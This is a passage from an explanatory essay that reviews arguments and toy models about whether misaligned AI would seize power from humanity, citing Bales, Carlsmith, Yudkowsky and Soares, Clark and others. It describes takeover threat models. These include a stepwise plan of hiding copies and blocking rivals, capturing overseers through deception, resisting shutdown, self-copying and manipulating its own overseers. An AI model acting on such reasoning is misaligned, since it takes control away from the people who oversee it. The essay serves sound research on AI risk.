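If an AI did gain power over people for these reasons, it would plausibly dominate them, but this partly depends on how strictly we define domination. Suppose a rich AI hires people at good wages. On a strict view, power over people is domination unless its holder exercises it for their benefit. The AI pays wages for its own ends, so it dominates its employees. On a looser view, there is no domination if the employees do in fact benefit. Bales leans towards the strict view, and adds that we must weigh the harm of domination against the benefits. By this standard, many human employers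 probably dominate their staff as well, so domination alone may be far from a disaster. If the AI used force instead, both views would count it as domination. (Whether force would serve an AI better than trade is a separate dispute.)

An AI that gains power is less likely to incapacitate or disenfranchise humans if its goals are narrow. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. A goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, would be broad, while a goal of only giving advice on a single trade within the next minute would be narrow.

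A system with narrow goals has little reason to control civilisation. To protect itself from people, it might only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. A system with a broad goal might extract as much work from people as it could. It might also suppress even minor interference, since that would slightly reduce how much it achieved. And it would have a reason to direct all of civilisation's resources towards its goal, which would disenfranchise humanity. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals.

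Even narrow goals do not guarantee safety. If a huge number of systems each controlled people in minor ways, the total effect might be severe. If taking control of civilisation were very easy, a coalition of systems with narrow goals might agree to do it and use that control to serve all their goals. Bales also counts a goal as narrow only if the system doesn't care about tiny improvements in its chance of success, so Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips does not have a narrow goal.

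### The Goldilocks zone

The argument from labour and threats works only within a range of AI capabilities that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. AI systems in this range are strong enough to dominate people but still need human labour or fear human interference. Less capable systems are too weak to gain power over people. More capable systems can do every job better than people and have little to fear from them, so they have little reason to control people.

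If AI improves fairly continuously, it should at some point be able to exert substantial power over humans while still needing or fearing them. But this stage may not exist, because any system with that much power might already be so capable that it no longer needed or feared humans. Much depends on whether AI abilities advance together. Bales points out that a system might be good at what it needs to seize power but weak in other ways. For instance, it might be superb at hacking and persuasion but still need people to repair power lines.

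Alternatively, the zone might exist but AI systems might soon leave it. Bales suggests that an AI might disempower people while they mattered to it and later leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. If there were many AI systems, some would probably always be in the zone, but this might not matter much, because those systems could use other AI systems for labour instead of people, or because more capable systems might decide what happened to humans.

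An AI might also stop needing human workers before it stops being at risk from human interference. People could still build a rival AI that was dangerous to it, even if they were not dangerous themselves. The upper limit of the zone might therefore be much higher than a comparison of human and machine labour would suggest.

People would not necessarily be safe above the zone either. Bales notes that very capable systems might change the world dramatically, and would have one less reason to avoid harming people who were of no use to them. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that once machines replace people's participation, human institutions can grow without ensuring that people flourish. This is a reason to fear neglect even if no one wants power over people.

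### Taking what people need

Bales's other repair applies even if AI systems don't want control over people. Gaining power-to doesn't always leave someone worse off, but some ways of getting and using it do. A new mining technology can leave everyone with more metal, but if an AI takes land, energy or factories that are in short supply, others have less. Using power can also harm bystanders, as when draining a marsh or poisoning a river changes the conditions in which they live.

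An AI could take resources that people need even if people posed no threat and offered it nothing, just as people drain a marsh for farmland without fearing the frogs or wanting their labour. The AI would have to be strong enough to take the resources, but the argument does not need a Goldilocks zone, because it still applies however capable the AI becomes. If anything, a more capable AI could make use of more resources.

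The argument about incapacitation again relies mostly on AI systems having broad goals. Systems with modest goals need modest resources, although a great many of them could together exhaust the world's resources. A system with an unbounded goal might take nearly everything if it could. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the extreme conclusion that an AI might take even the atoms in human bodies. Bales replies that nobody has shown that AI systems will have such broad goals, and that the claim also relies on other disputable assumptions.

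Very small-scale experiments provide evidence that helping one party can leave another with less power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each tried to reach target squares, and boxes could block their way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to work out the user's goal and help with it, and others to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much someone's actions influence the state of the world, in this case three moves later. Neither kind of training took the bystander's interests into account. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

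| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | The same, when the assistant served the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three moves | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on the target itself. In others, it repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants serving an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze it to remove that noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it. Greater ability did not always make things worse,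 and the objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable types of assistant.

The high rates partly reflect the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box that trapped it. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the bystander counted as disempowered even though the trained assistant had only failed to help. The simulated bystander also could not learn to respond to the assistant's actions.

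Still, none of these assistants had a goal anywhere near as broad as running the world. They harmed the bystander because the grid was small and their training gave no weight to the bystander's interests. This suggests that broad goals matter to Bales's argument mainly because they make resources scarce, and that resources can be scarce for other reasons. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase both parties' empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had previously lost, with no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets.

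An AI could disenfranchise people by turning its power-to into power over them, or by leaving them too few resources to build the civilisation they want. It could also leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. People might then have a flourishing society but no say in the far larger civilisation around them. An AI might accept this division because it cared a little about human autonomy, or because people had weapons destructive enough that taking the Earth was not worth the risk. Bales leaves open whether this division would count as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad it would be, which is a question about catastrophe rather than power.

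Bales concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is relatively strong if, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume, AI systems are far more capable than humans, have broad goals and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Without those assumptions, AI systems might still dominate humans in some respects or take some of what humans need, but it is much harder to argue that humanity would lose nearly everything.

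### Unfamiliar kinds of power

Both of Bales's arguments involve familiar kinds of power, such as wealth, labour and land. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would seek these. What an agent considers useful depends on its world model, its internal representation of how the world works. The paper argues that the usual case for danger relies on an unstated assumption that AGIs will have world models like ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether they would pursue the kinds of power people worry about, or any kind people would recognise.

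This weakens the argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe but does not make AGIs safe. The paper also points out that an AGI with a non-human world model might discover kinds of power that humans have not recognized. People guard banks, armies and computer networks because they know what these can do, but they could easily fail to guard something whose importance they have not noticed.

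The objection weakens the argument from labour and threats more than the argument from resources. An AI would be unlikely to try to control people as workers or rivals unless it represented them as something like workers or rivals. But it could use up people's water or heat their rivers without having any concept of people. A dangerous AI's world model could also be only so strange, because the AI would have to predict the physical world well enough to change it.

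The objection also seems weaker for language models, because they learn so much from human writing. *Instrumental succession*, which also criticises anthropomorphic assumptions about AI, calls them "already humanized AIs". If they understand the world largely as we do, they will know what money, laws and governments can do, and we have less reason to expect them to seek unfamiliar kinds of power.

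## Why would an AI that is indifferent to humans act against them?

An AI would not have to hate people to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They predict that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like today's techniques to build superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They expect such an AI to have many strange preferences, perhaps millions. Some would be open-ended, so more resources would always help satisfy them, and none would be best satisfied by keeping today's humans alive, happy and free.

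In *Book Review* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who would add only "probably" to the book's title, argues that people can't count on surviving as workers, trading partners or pets. A superintelligence could build better workers, do more with our atoms than it would gain by trading with us, and design better pets if it enjoyed having them. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* compares people to horses, which outlived their economic usefulness because some humans like having them around. An AI that liked having us around would spare us too, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little.

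All this removes reasons to keep people, but an indifferent agent would also need a reason to act against them. Few people make an effort to destroy every object they have no use for. The book's defenders offer three such reasons. People depend on matter, energy and land that the AI could use. The AI's industry might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. And people might interfere with its plans.

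### Matter, energy and land

The best-known version of the resource argument is from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms" it could use for something else. Human bodies are a very small part of the resources such an AI could use. Farmland, sunlight and metals would be far more useful for industry, and people can't live without farmland and sunlight.

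Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns some of its resources to each region and takes an action there. Those resources limit which actions it can take, and the action determines the region's next state and what resources the agent gets back. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total. Suppose humans live in region h. The agent is "indifferent" to h if it gives every possible state of h the same score, so that a thriving city there scores the same as an empty quarry.

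For example, suppose the agent starts with 10 units of energy and cares only about how many factories it builds outside region h. Each factory takes 4 units, so it can build two and have 2 units left over. If stripping region h takes 2 units and yields 5, the agent can use its spare units to strip the region and then build a third factory. Its best plan includes stripping region h because this raises its score from 2 to 3, and it loses nothing by ruining the region.

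The main theorem generalises this example. It has five conditions:

- The agent is indifferent to region h.
- Region h offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back at every step whatever resources it used and at some step produces new ones. (Here the 2 units come back with 3 more.)
- The cheap lunch uses only resources that the agent's plan for the other regions leaves free.
- The new resources cover everything extra that this plan needs.
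- The plan scores higher than anything the agent could achieve outside h without extra resources.

If all five conditions hold, every optimal plan includes at least one action in region h that produces new resources. The last condition matters because without it the extra energy could be useless. If a factory cost 7 units, for example, the agent could build only one with either 10 or 13 units. Stripping the region would then be one of several equally good plans, and the agent might or might not choose it.

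Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the result still holds if the agent cares a little about region h, as long as its gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the best and worst scores it could give to h. In the example, the agent gains one factory, so it would still strip the region if it thought the difference between a city and a quarry was worth half a factory.

Even an agent that cares more about the human region might not leave it alone. In a second toy model, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a digit, which ruins it permanently, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on 1s in the human region, it burns nearly the whole region, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it places some value on them, it turns some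 of the digits into 1s and burns the rest. Either way, it destroys whatever pattern the inhabitants preferred, because it has its own ideal for every digit. An agent that wanted strongly enough to keep the region unchanged would leave it alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that the real Earth would be well worth stripping for resources. Each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds another 100 million joules or so of chemical energy. They argue that the far greater supply of energy in space would not protect the Earth, because an AI could use both. Anyone who claims that an AI would leave the Earth alone would have to show that using it takes more resources than it yields, and humans have long got more out of the Earth than they put in. In their model, though, the agent values only the final state and can take as many steps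 as it likes. A real AI with limited time might well start with the asteroids, but this would only delay its use of the Earth.

The theorem shows that the agent will get something out of region h, but not that it will ruin the region. The agent could put solar panels in an empty desert, or buy ore from the inhabitants. In the example, it strips the region because it is given no other way to get energy there.

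The model also has no second agent. Region h responds to the agent's actions according to fixed rules, and nobody there can plan a defence or propose a deal. If people could make stripping their region take 6 units of energy instead of 2, the agent would lose energy by trying. If they would give it 5 units of energy in exchange for 2 units of work, it would do just as well by trading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this. They predict that an agent will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force, and that force will stop being the worse option if the agent gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The model does not show how likely such a lead is.

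The resource mechanism therefore requires an AI that can always use more resources, cares little about what happens to people, and can take what it wants and gain more than it loses by doing so. Bales pointed out that the motive to take resources does not weaken as the AI becomes more powerful.

### Heat and waste

An AI could also destroy people's living conditions without wanting anything they have. Soares gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that covers the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Mowshowitz mentions heat, because an AI would have to limit how much energy it generated on Earth to keep humans alive.

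Nearly all the energy a factory uses becomes heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. The rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an industry that released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would warm the planet by roughly 50 degrees Celsius. Solar power adds little heat, because most of it would have arrived anyway, but fusion and geothermal power add more. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine self-copying factories spreading across the shallow sea floor, running on fusion and geothermal power.

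This mechanism requires industry on an enormous scale, located on or near the Earth, and an owner unwilling to pay for preventing the damage. It does not require people to be dangerous or to own anything valuable. The AI gains nothing from the harm itself and saves only the cost of avoiding it, for example by building its factories in space. A weak preference for human survival might be enough if that cost were low. Greater strength works in both directions here, because a more capable AI could build more industry but could also move it off the planet more cheaply. (How little it might cost an AI to spare humanity is a question about what would follow a takeover.)

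### Switches and rivals

People might also get in the AI's way on purpose. They could switch it off, give it a different goal or build another superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the last of these is especially urgent, because a rival might destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe, and the first AI doesn't control when somebody will build one. They think this might even lead a young AI to act before it was ready.

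They describe what they would do in the AI's place. The AI would first avoid alarming anyone while placing copies of itself where people wouldn't look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. It would then hire people for small, separate tasks, none of them suspicious, until it had its own factories. Next, it would prevent anyone from using nuclear weapons against those factories. Finally, it would stop everyone, including its own developer, from building a competitor.

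Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent AI would choose the plan most likely to work, even if a gentler one were available. A plan that takes a week leaves less time for things to go wrong than one that takes a century, and a plan in which other agents decide little is easier to control. So they see no reason for the AI to spend a hundred years persuading people to stop having children. But they say it would prefer speed and control "all else equal", and a sudden attack on eight billion people, some of them with nuclear weapons, could be much more likely to fail than decades of lawful growth.

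They also discuss the hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. In their view, superintelligences that had already agreed to divide the available resources would have the same reason as a single AI to stop people from creating another one that would claim a share.

As with Bales's Goldilocks zone, the threat mechanism should weaken as the AI pulls ahead and people can no longer do it real damage. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that, instead of taking away humanity's ability to build rivals, the AI could become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that this may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes substantial resources. Even if the AI feared humans for only a few years, that could be long enough to lead it to kill everyone.

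Dung turns the threat and resource mechanisms into a general argument. Disempowering humanity would remove a likely source of interference and give an AI access to enormous resources, both of which would help with almost any misaligned goal. An AI that pursues its goals efficiently will try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can, believes that doing so would help, and expects the drawbacks to be relatively small. Dung thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would meet all three conditions. People have similarly destroyed gorillas' habitat for space without wanting there to be fewer gorillas. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, because killing everyone would be a simple way to stop interference and an AI that didn't need human labour would have little reason to keep people alive.

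The third condition looks easy to meet partly because of how Dung defines his terms. He calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This leaves out the risk of failure, which could be the largest drawback for any real system. The main drawback he discusses is that the AI would have to divert resources from, say, making paperclips. He does not compare the outcome of disempowering humanity with what the AI could have gained by leaving people in charge and working with them. His argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that is already far stronger than humanity and knows it.

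Dung also answers the objection that few humans try to disempower everyone else. Like Carlsmith, he replies that no human could do it, and he adds that those who would refrain even if they could are people who care about others. But he concedes that human restraint may have messier sources. Some people dislike being the centre of attention, for example, and an AI might have equally odd inhibitions. He answers that a messy mind isn't necessarily friendly, and that present training methods seem to produce systems with a clear final goal, set by the reward function. The claim about training is doubtful. Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained systems do not aim at the reward used to train them.

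### Does a cost to be reduced mean people to be harmed?

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, isolates the threat mechanism and asks what follows from it alone. His "veto" is people's standing power to limit, change or switch off an AI. Suppose an AI would achieve 100 points' worth of its goal if nobody ever intervened. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will, and this would cost it 60 points on average, its expected loss is 6 points and it can expect to achieve 94. In general,

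expected achievement = X − vL,

where X is what it would achieve without any intervention, v is the chance of an intervention and L is the average loss if one happens. Reducing v helps the AI whether it wants paperclips or decimals of pi.

Clark calls this result almost true by definition, and most of his paper concerns its conditions. Achieving the goal must require the AI to keep running, with the same goal, for some time. The goal must not by its nature require people to exist and do well. And the AI must see no value in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes may want to keep them. An AI that is unsure what its goal should be may also want to keep them, because a person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Clark also points out that the result shows that people's power to veto an AI's actions reduces what it can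 expect to achieve, but not by how much. Hardware failures have the same effect, and if an AI gives people little reason to intervene, the effect of their veto may be negligible.

To test whether AI models would reach this argument by themselves, he gave eight models from different companies a bare description of an agent with a fixed goal, an override held by people, and no benefit from correction, and asked what follows. Of 79 answers, 76 included the point that a possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, and 60 also stated clearly that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models gave the complete argument in most of their answers. This shows that current models can work out the incentive from its premises, but it is not evidence that they have such goals themselves.

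An AI could respond to the cost in several ways, and most of them don't require violence.

| Response | How it affects the AI's expected loss | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The AI accepts the loss | They keep control |
| Indispensability | People hesitate to switch off something they rely on | They gain from its work but may come to depend on it |
| Negotiation and influence | People see less reason to intervene | They may be well informed and content, or deceived |
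| Bypass | The AI runs on computers and power supplies beyond people's reach | They lose control of the AI but not necessarily anything else |
| Removal | Nobody is left who can intervene | They lose their lives or the means to resist |

Clark's claim does not determine which response is best, because that depends on what the AI would lose by each one and how likely each is to work. While the AI still relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs, removing them would deprive it of that help. Suppose that this loss would take away 20 points in the example. Even if removal were certain to succeed and brought no other losses, the AI would have 80 points, fewer than the 94 it could expect by accepting the veto. If the AI were nearly self-sufficient and would lose only 1 point, success would leave it with 99. If failure meant 0, an attempt would then be better than accepting the veto only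 if its chance of success were above about 95%.

Even then, removal has to compete with the other responses. If the AI could halve the chance of an intervention by being open about its work, it could expect 97 points without fighting anyone. An AI that was certain to win would still do slightly better by removing people, at 99, but one with a 97% chance of winning would not. Clark's numbers could come out either way, and he concludes only that a capable AI would make the comparison. (Whether seizing power would beat everything an AI could gain peacefully depends on more than the veto.)

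An AI threatened by humans would not necessarily harm them, since it might move its computers out of their reach instead. It would then have little to gain from attacking people to stop them from switching it off. They could still build a rival, so it might want to monitor their research or agree with them on limits to it. This would restrict human freedom, perhaps severely, but it would fall far short of extinction. An agreement could also reduce the danger to both sides. Clark notes that if an AI could verifiably bind itself not to undermine the veto, the conflict would become a bargaining problem, which his calculation cannot represent.

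An AI could also weaken people's veto, and leave them with no real control, without hurting anyone. Clark distinguishes trust, where well-informed people see no need to intervene, from capture, where the AI has distorted their information or weakened their ability to act together. Counting interventions alone wouldn't distinguish the two. Under capture, the off switch would remain, but the AI would have ensured that nobody decided to use it, which would disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense.

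Clark argues that even an AI devoted to human welfare might manipulate its overseers. It would have no reason to kill the people it wanted to help, but it might see its overseers as an obstacle to helping them. He estimates, very roughly, that 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at the leading AI companies and their regulators. If the AI simply added up everyone's welfare, and if manipulation harmed only the overseers, then even destroying all of their welfare would lower the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. Almost any worthwhile gain for everyone else would outweigh that loss. The result changes if losing control of their future itself harms all 8.1 billion people, because the harm from manipulation then grows with the whole population.

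## When would seizing power beat an AI's best peaceful option?

People have resources that an AI could use, and they can switch it off. Both facts give it some incentive to disempower them, but agents have some incentive to do many things they never do. A commuter would get home sooner if she ran every red light, but she stops because she could lose far more in a crash than she would gain by saving a few minutes.

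*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) summarises a general version of this point made by the philosopher Nate Sharadin. An action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action, so we learn little from knowing that power is useful until we know what else the AI could do. The AI may have a more direct way to reach its goal, and trying to disempower humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits.

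In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith similarly criticizes his own 2021 report for leaving instrumental convergence too vague. To predict what an AI will do, he says, we have to compare its best plan for seizing power with its best plan that leaves people in charge, taking into account everything the AI cares about. He first set out this comparison in July 2024, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He begins there with conditions on how an AI plans and what it wants, because the comparison matters only for AIs that meet them.

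### Planning and patience

An AI that seizes power as a means to something else must be able to make plans, and those plans must determine what it does. A language model, for example, may write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. The AI must also stick to its plan, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day.

To seize power, an AI also has to think of a plan for doing so. Carlsmith says it might overlook such a plan either because the plan is bad by the AI's own standards or by mistake, and he gives an example of each. Someone fetching coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to secure it, and would reject the idea immediately if it came up. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. Only the first reason gives lasting reassurance, because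 an AI that overlooks a plan by mistake may think of it later.

To have a motive for seizing power, an AI must care at least a little about the results of its actions in the world, and it must care about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time.

Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet most of these conditions by default. Companies want systems that can design an experiment or run a business, which requires planning toward results. He is less sure about the time condition. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the whole future. But some tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years. Training might also produce long-term concerns by accident. For example, an AI that learned to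 avoid harm might come to care about harm in the distant future.

### Comparing the options

For an AI that meets these conditions, the decision depends on five factors. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to move abroad and live under a false name.

| Factor | Symbol | In the employee's case |
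|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the best peaceful option | B | How much she likes her present job and salary |
| Ambition, or the value of success | W | What $10 million would be worth to her as a fugitive |
| Inhibition, or the cost of the path | c | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Aversion to failure, set by the value of failing | L | How bad it would be if the hack failed or the police caught her |
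| Chance of success | p | About 50%, by her own estimate |

Carlsmith describes the comparison in words and diagrams, but we can also write it as a formula. A rational AI will seize power only if

pW + (1 − p)L − c > B.

The left side is the average value of trying, minus c, which measures how bad the AI considers what it would have to do along the way. For simplicity, c is the same whether or not the AI succeeds. Every term reflects the AI's own point of view, so an AI that overestimated its chances might attempt a takeover that was almost certain to fail.

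Suppose that successfully seizing power is worth 1 to an AI, failing is worth 0, and trying reduces its payoff by 0.05 whether or not it succeeds. If the AI is easily satisfied and its best peaceful option is worth 0.9, it will try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If it is hungry for resources and its best peaceful option is worth 0.01, a chance above 6% is enough. Both AIs would gain from having power, so the instrumental convergence thesis is true of both, but with a 50% chance of success, only the resource-hungry AI would try to seize it.

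The other terms can matter just as much. This table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, with one number changed at a time.

| Situation | Easily satisfied AI (B = 0.9) | Resource-hungry AI (B = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 95% | 6% |
| No inhibitions (c = 0) | 90% | 1% |
| Strong inhibitions (c = 0.5) | Never | 51% |
| Failure is much worse than nothing (L = −0.5) | 97% | 37% |
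| The prize is worth half as much (W = 0.5) | Never | 12% |

How much an AI would gain by seizing power depends on which kind of takeover is possible. Carlsmith points out that you might like to be given a flourishing kingdom, but not if you could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed allies would also have to share what it won. If the resource-hungry AI had to divide the world equally with three others that wanted different things, success would be worth about 0.25 to it, and it would need a 24% chance of success, instead of 6%, for seizing power to beat its best peaceful option.

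The same comparison applies to smaller acts, such as an AI resisting shutdown or secretly copying itself to another computer. These offer less than control of the world, but they may be easier and carry milder penalties, so an AI may have good reason to try one even if a takeover isn't worthwhile. Carlsmith notes that a takeover might begin this way, with AI systems that want only somewhat more freedom or a better chance of survival.

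### When success is almost certain

The classic arguments for AI risk rarely cover these trade-offs. Carlsmith thinks this is because they focus on a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. He uses a slightly stronger version of Bostrom's concept, in which the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

Such an advantage reduces the formula to W > B. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that it doesn't mind using, so c is close to zero. The AI will then take over if doing so would get it even slightly more of what it wants, and this requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence.

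Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its paperclips shows how weak an AI's reason for seizing power could be. In a version that Carlsmith recalls from the book *Superintelligence*, the AI wants to make only one paperclip, and it takes over the world to be more certain that it has done so.

Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has made its paperclip, and taking over the world would make it 99.99999% sure. If the takeover has no drawbacks and is certain to succeed, the AI goes ahead, even though its confidence rises by less than one part in a million. But if people would respond to a failed attempt by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip, a one-in-a-million chance of failure is enough to deter it. Carlsmith's example uses a 1% chance of failure, which is thousands of times higher than needed to deter this AI.

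Other motives could also deter the AI. Carlsmith imagines somebody who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with their family. If conquering the world meant a month away from home, they would accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. A deadline would help too, because an AI that cared only about having a paperclip at noon would have no reason to keep checking afterward. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that a powerful enough AI could take over without missing anything else it valued, but this assumes even more power than the argument did at first.

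The claim that inhibitions wouldn't matter is harder to assess. In the classic argument, an AI that has learned never to lie or kill searches for the nearest plan that its inhibitions don't cover. It might deceive people in a way that doesn't match its internal concept of lying, or design another system that lacks the inhibition against killing and have that system do it. An AI that is too inhibited would also be useless.

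Carlsmith replies that this depends on having many paths to choose from, which differs from having a high chance of success. If an AI were sure to win by hacking into data centres but had no other way to win, a rough aversion to hacking might be enough to stop it. He expects many paths and a high chance of success usually to go together, but if trainers had good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could also give it many inhibitions at once, against lying, manipulating people, hacking and takeover itself. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that safety will depend more on an AI's readiness to reject such actions than on whether it shares people's long-term goals. In the formula, this readiness would be a very large c, and even a resource-hungry AI would not attempt a takeover that it was sure to win.

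This reply works only if the inhibition covers what the AI would have to do to seize power. An aversion to familiar kinds of lying and theft could fail in a situation that trainers never imagined, and a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding such situations. The formula doesn't predict how well training will work, but it does show that classic arguments depend both on power being useful and on inhibitions being either weak or easy to avoid.

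In a comment on the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett objects that a takeover can be easy and still not be worthwhile. As an AI becomes stronger, it may lose less by taking over, but it may also gain less compared with compromising. A very strong AI could, for instance, earn a fortune lawfully. In the formula, B rises towards W while c falls towards zero, and the result depends on whether W − B or c shrinks faster. If taking over involved no loss or risk, any remaining advantage would still favour it, so Barnett's objection is strongest if some loss or risk always remains.

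Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. Many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist. Some would work at the same company and might help guard against the new one, and others would belong to competitors that were also advancing quickly.

Several AI systems might have such an advantage together even if none had it alone. Carlsmith thinks a joint advantage would be much harder to avoid, because the guards would be powerful AI systems that might also turn against people. But a joint takeover would need more explanation than a takeover by one AI. Every necessary participant would have to be misaligned, be able to coordinate with the others, and prefer a share of the power they seized to a deal that left people with real power. Alternatively, each AI might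 stop obeying people for its own reasons, without any agreement. If this happened slowly, people would have time to deal with one before the next stopped obeying.

### What raises the value of peace

People disagree sharply about how much an AI would value its best peaceful option. Another commenter on the 2024 essay thinks the value would be very close to zero. The commenter expects almost no overlap between the AI's values and human ones, and doubts that people could commit to sharing the future with it. If the commenter is right, most misaligned AIs belong in the resource-hungry column of the table.

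But an AI can have different values from people and still be easy to satisfy. Tarsney distinguishes "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best, from "hard to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as the worst. An easily pleased AI might have very strange tastes and still do well under human rule. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such tastes, even if unintended, are not dangerous in themselves but become dangerous if developers make escaping human control the AI's best way to satisfy them. If an AI wanted something that cost almost nothing to provide, such as a high score on its tasks, refusing it would lower B for no good reason.

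An AI's attitude to risk can matter as much as the size of its ambitions. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and every extra unit of resources makes equally many, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it peaceful.

Now suppose that extra wealth matters less and less to the AI the more it has, and that it values a wealth of w dollars at

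u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This AI gets about 98% of the value of owning everything from its first $394. Even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay, it would prefer an offer of $394 to a 50% chance of owning everything, because 51% of about 98% is, before rounding, just over 50%. If it were ten thousand times less averse to risk, it would need an offer of about $3.94 million, which is still a tiny part of the universe.

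Forethought acknowledges that this approach fails if an AI is more confident of seizing power than of getting paid. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could easily be that confident. Extreme risk aversion can also encourage small crimes. For example, a sufficiently risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

The peaceful option is also worth more if people are less likely to end it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that receives one unit of reward at every step while it runs. At each step under human control, there is a chance s that people will shut it down forever. It can instead confront them, which costs C units and that step's reward but removes the danger permanently. With the discount rate γ, which sets how much later rewards count,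 the two options are worth

cooperation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

confrontation: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown s is 1% per step, cooperation is worth about 50 units and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by fighting. The AI will therefore fight if it would lose less than about 49 units. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.5, would not fight even if the chance of shutdown were 50% per step and it would lose only one step's reward by fighting.

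The example also shows how much people's behaviour can matter. If they reduced the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 units, and the AI would fight only if the cost were below about 8. If people became afraid of the AI and readier to switch it off, B would fall instead. (Whether the two sides could escape such a spiral of fear is a question about bargaining.)

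Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If the AI had to give up one unit to attempt it, and would be left with nothing if it failed, it would need a 52% chance of success to prefer confrontation when s is 1%, and a 93% chance when s is 0.1%. On the other hand, the model assumes that the AI gets no more after a takeover than before. This leaves out the motive to gain resources, and so makes peace look better than it would to an AI that wants more of them.

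Saklakov also claims, citing Turner and colleagues, that a misaligned AI would favour confrontation under almost all reward functions. But their main theorem guarantees only that at least half of relabelled goals favour the larger set of options. Under Saklakov's own formula, an AI will also tolerate some risk of shutdown if fighting would reduce its reward enough.

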